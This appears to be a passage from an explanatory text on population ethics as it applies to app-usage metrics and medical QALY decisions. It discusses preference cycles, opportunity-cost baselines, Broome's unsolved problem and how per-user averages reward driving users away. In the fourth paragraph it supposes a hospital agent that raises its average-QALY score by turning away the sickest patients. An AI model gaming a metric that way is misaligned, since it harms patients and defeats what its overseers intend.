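Only Ben would use both Version 1 and Version 2, and he prefers Version 2. Only Cleo would use both Version 2 and Version 3, and she prefers Version 3. Only Ana would use both Version 3 and Version 1, and she prefers Version 1. Under this rule, each version is therefore worse than one of the others, so a company that followed it could keep replacing its app forever.

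Unlike an unborn person, though, Cleo exists before she joins and is doing something else with her time. A builder can therefore fill in the missing entries with the value of what each person would do instead, which removes the cycle. This also changes the result for the larger app. If its users would otherwise have spent those 5 hours at quality 0.3, each of them loses 0.5 by using the app, for a total loss of 500. If the 100 users of the first version would also have spent their time at quality 0.3, they gain 500 in total. The main difficulty is measuring what users gave up, since an app records only what they do in it.

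Medicine cannot avoid the problem this way, because when a decision determines who will exist, there is no alternative life to compare with. Broome points out that a large share of medical decisions are of this kind, since a child whose life a doctor saves may later have children. Counting all those descendants is consistent, but it again favors a larger population, and he has never seen anyone recommend it for medical decisions with QALYs. He calls the problem unsolved. An agent that advises on fertility treatment would face it directly and could not solve it by choosing different quality weights.

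Using the average per user removes the reward for growth, since the first version of the app scores 8 per user and the second scores 1. However, it also rewards driving away users who gain less than the average. Suppose 100 users gain 8 each and another 50 gain 2 each, for an average of 6. If the app drives away the 50, the average rises to 8, although nobody who stays is better off and those who leave are worse off. A hospital agent that maximized average QALYs per admitted patient could similarly raise its score by turning away the sickest.

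New users also lower the average if they gain less than existing users, even when joining makes them better off and harms nobody. The average doesn't depend on the number of users, which is an advantage, but this means it ranks one user who gains 8 above a million who each gain 7.9.

A company testing a new version can prevent some of this by fixing the group in advance. It randomly assigns people to the old or new version and counts everyone it assigned, including those who leave. In the example, if departures count as 0, the average over all 150 people falls from 6 to 5.3, so driving people away no longer looks like an improvement. To decide whether to attract more users, the company still has to estimate what those people would otherwise do with their time.
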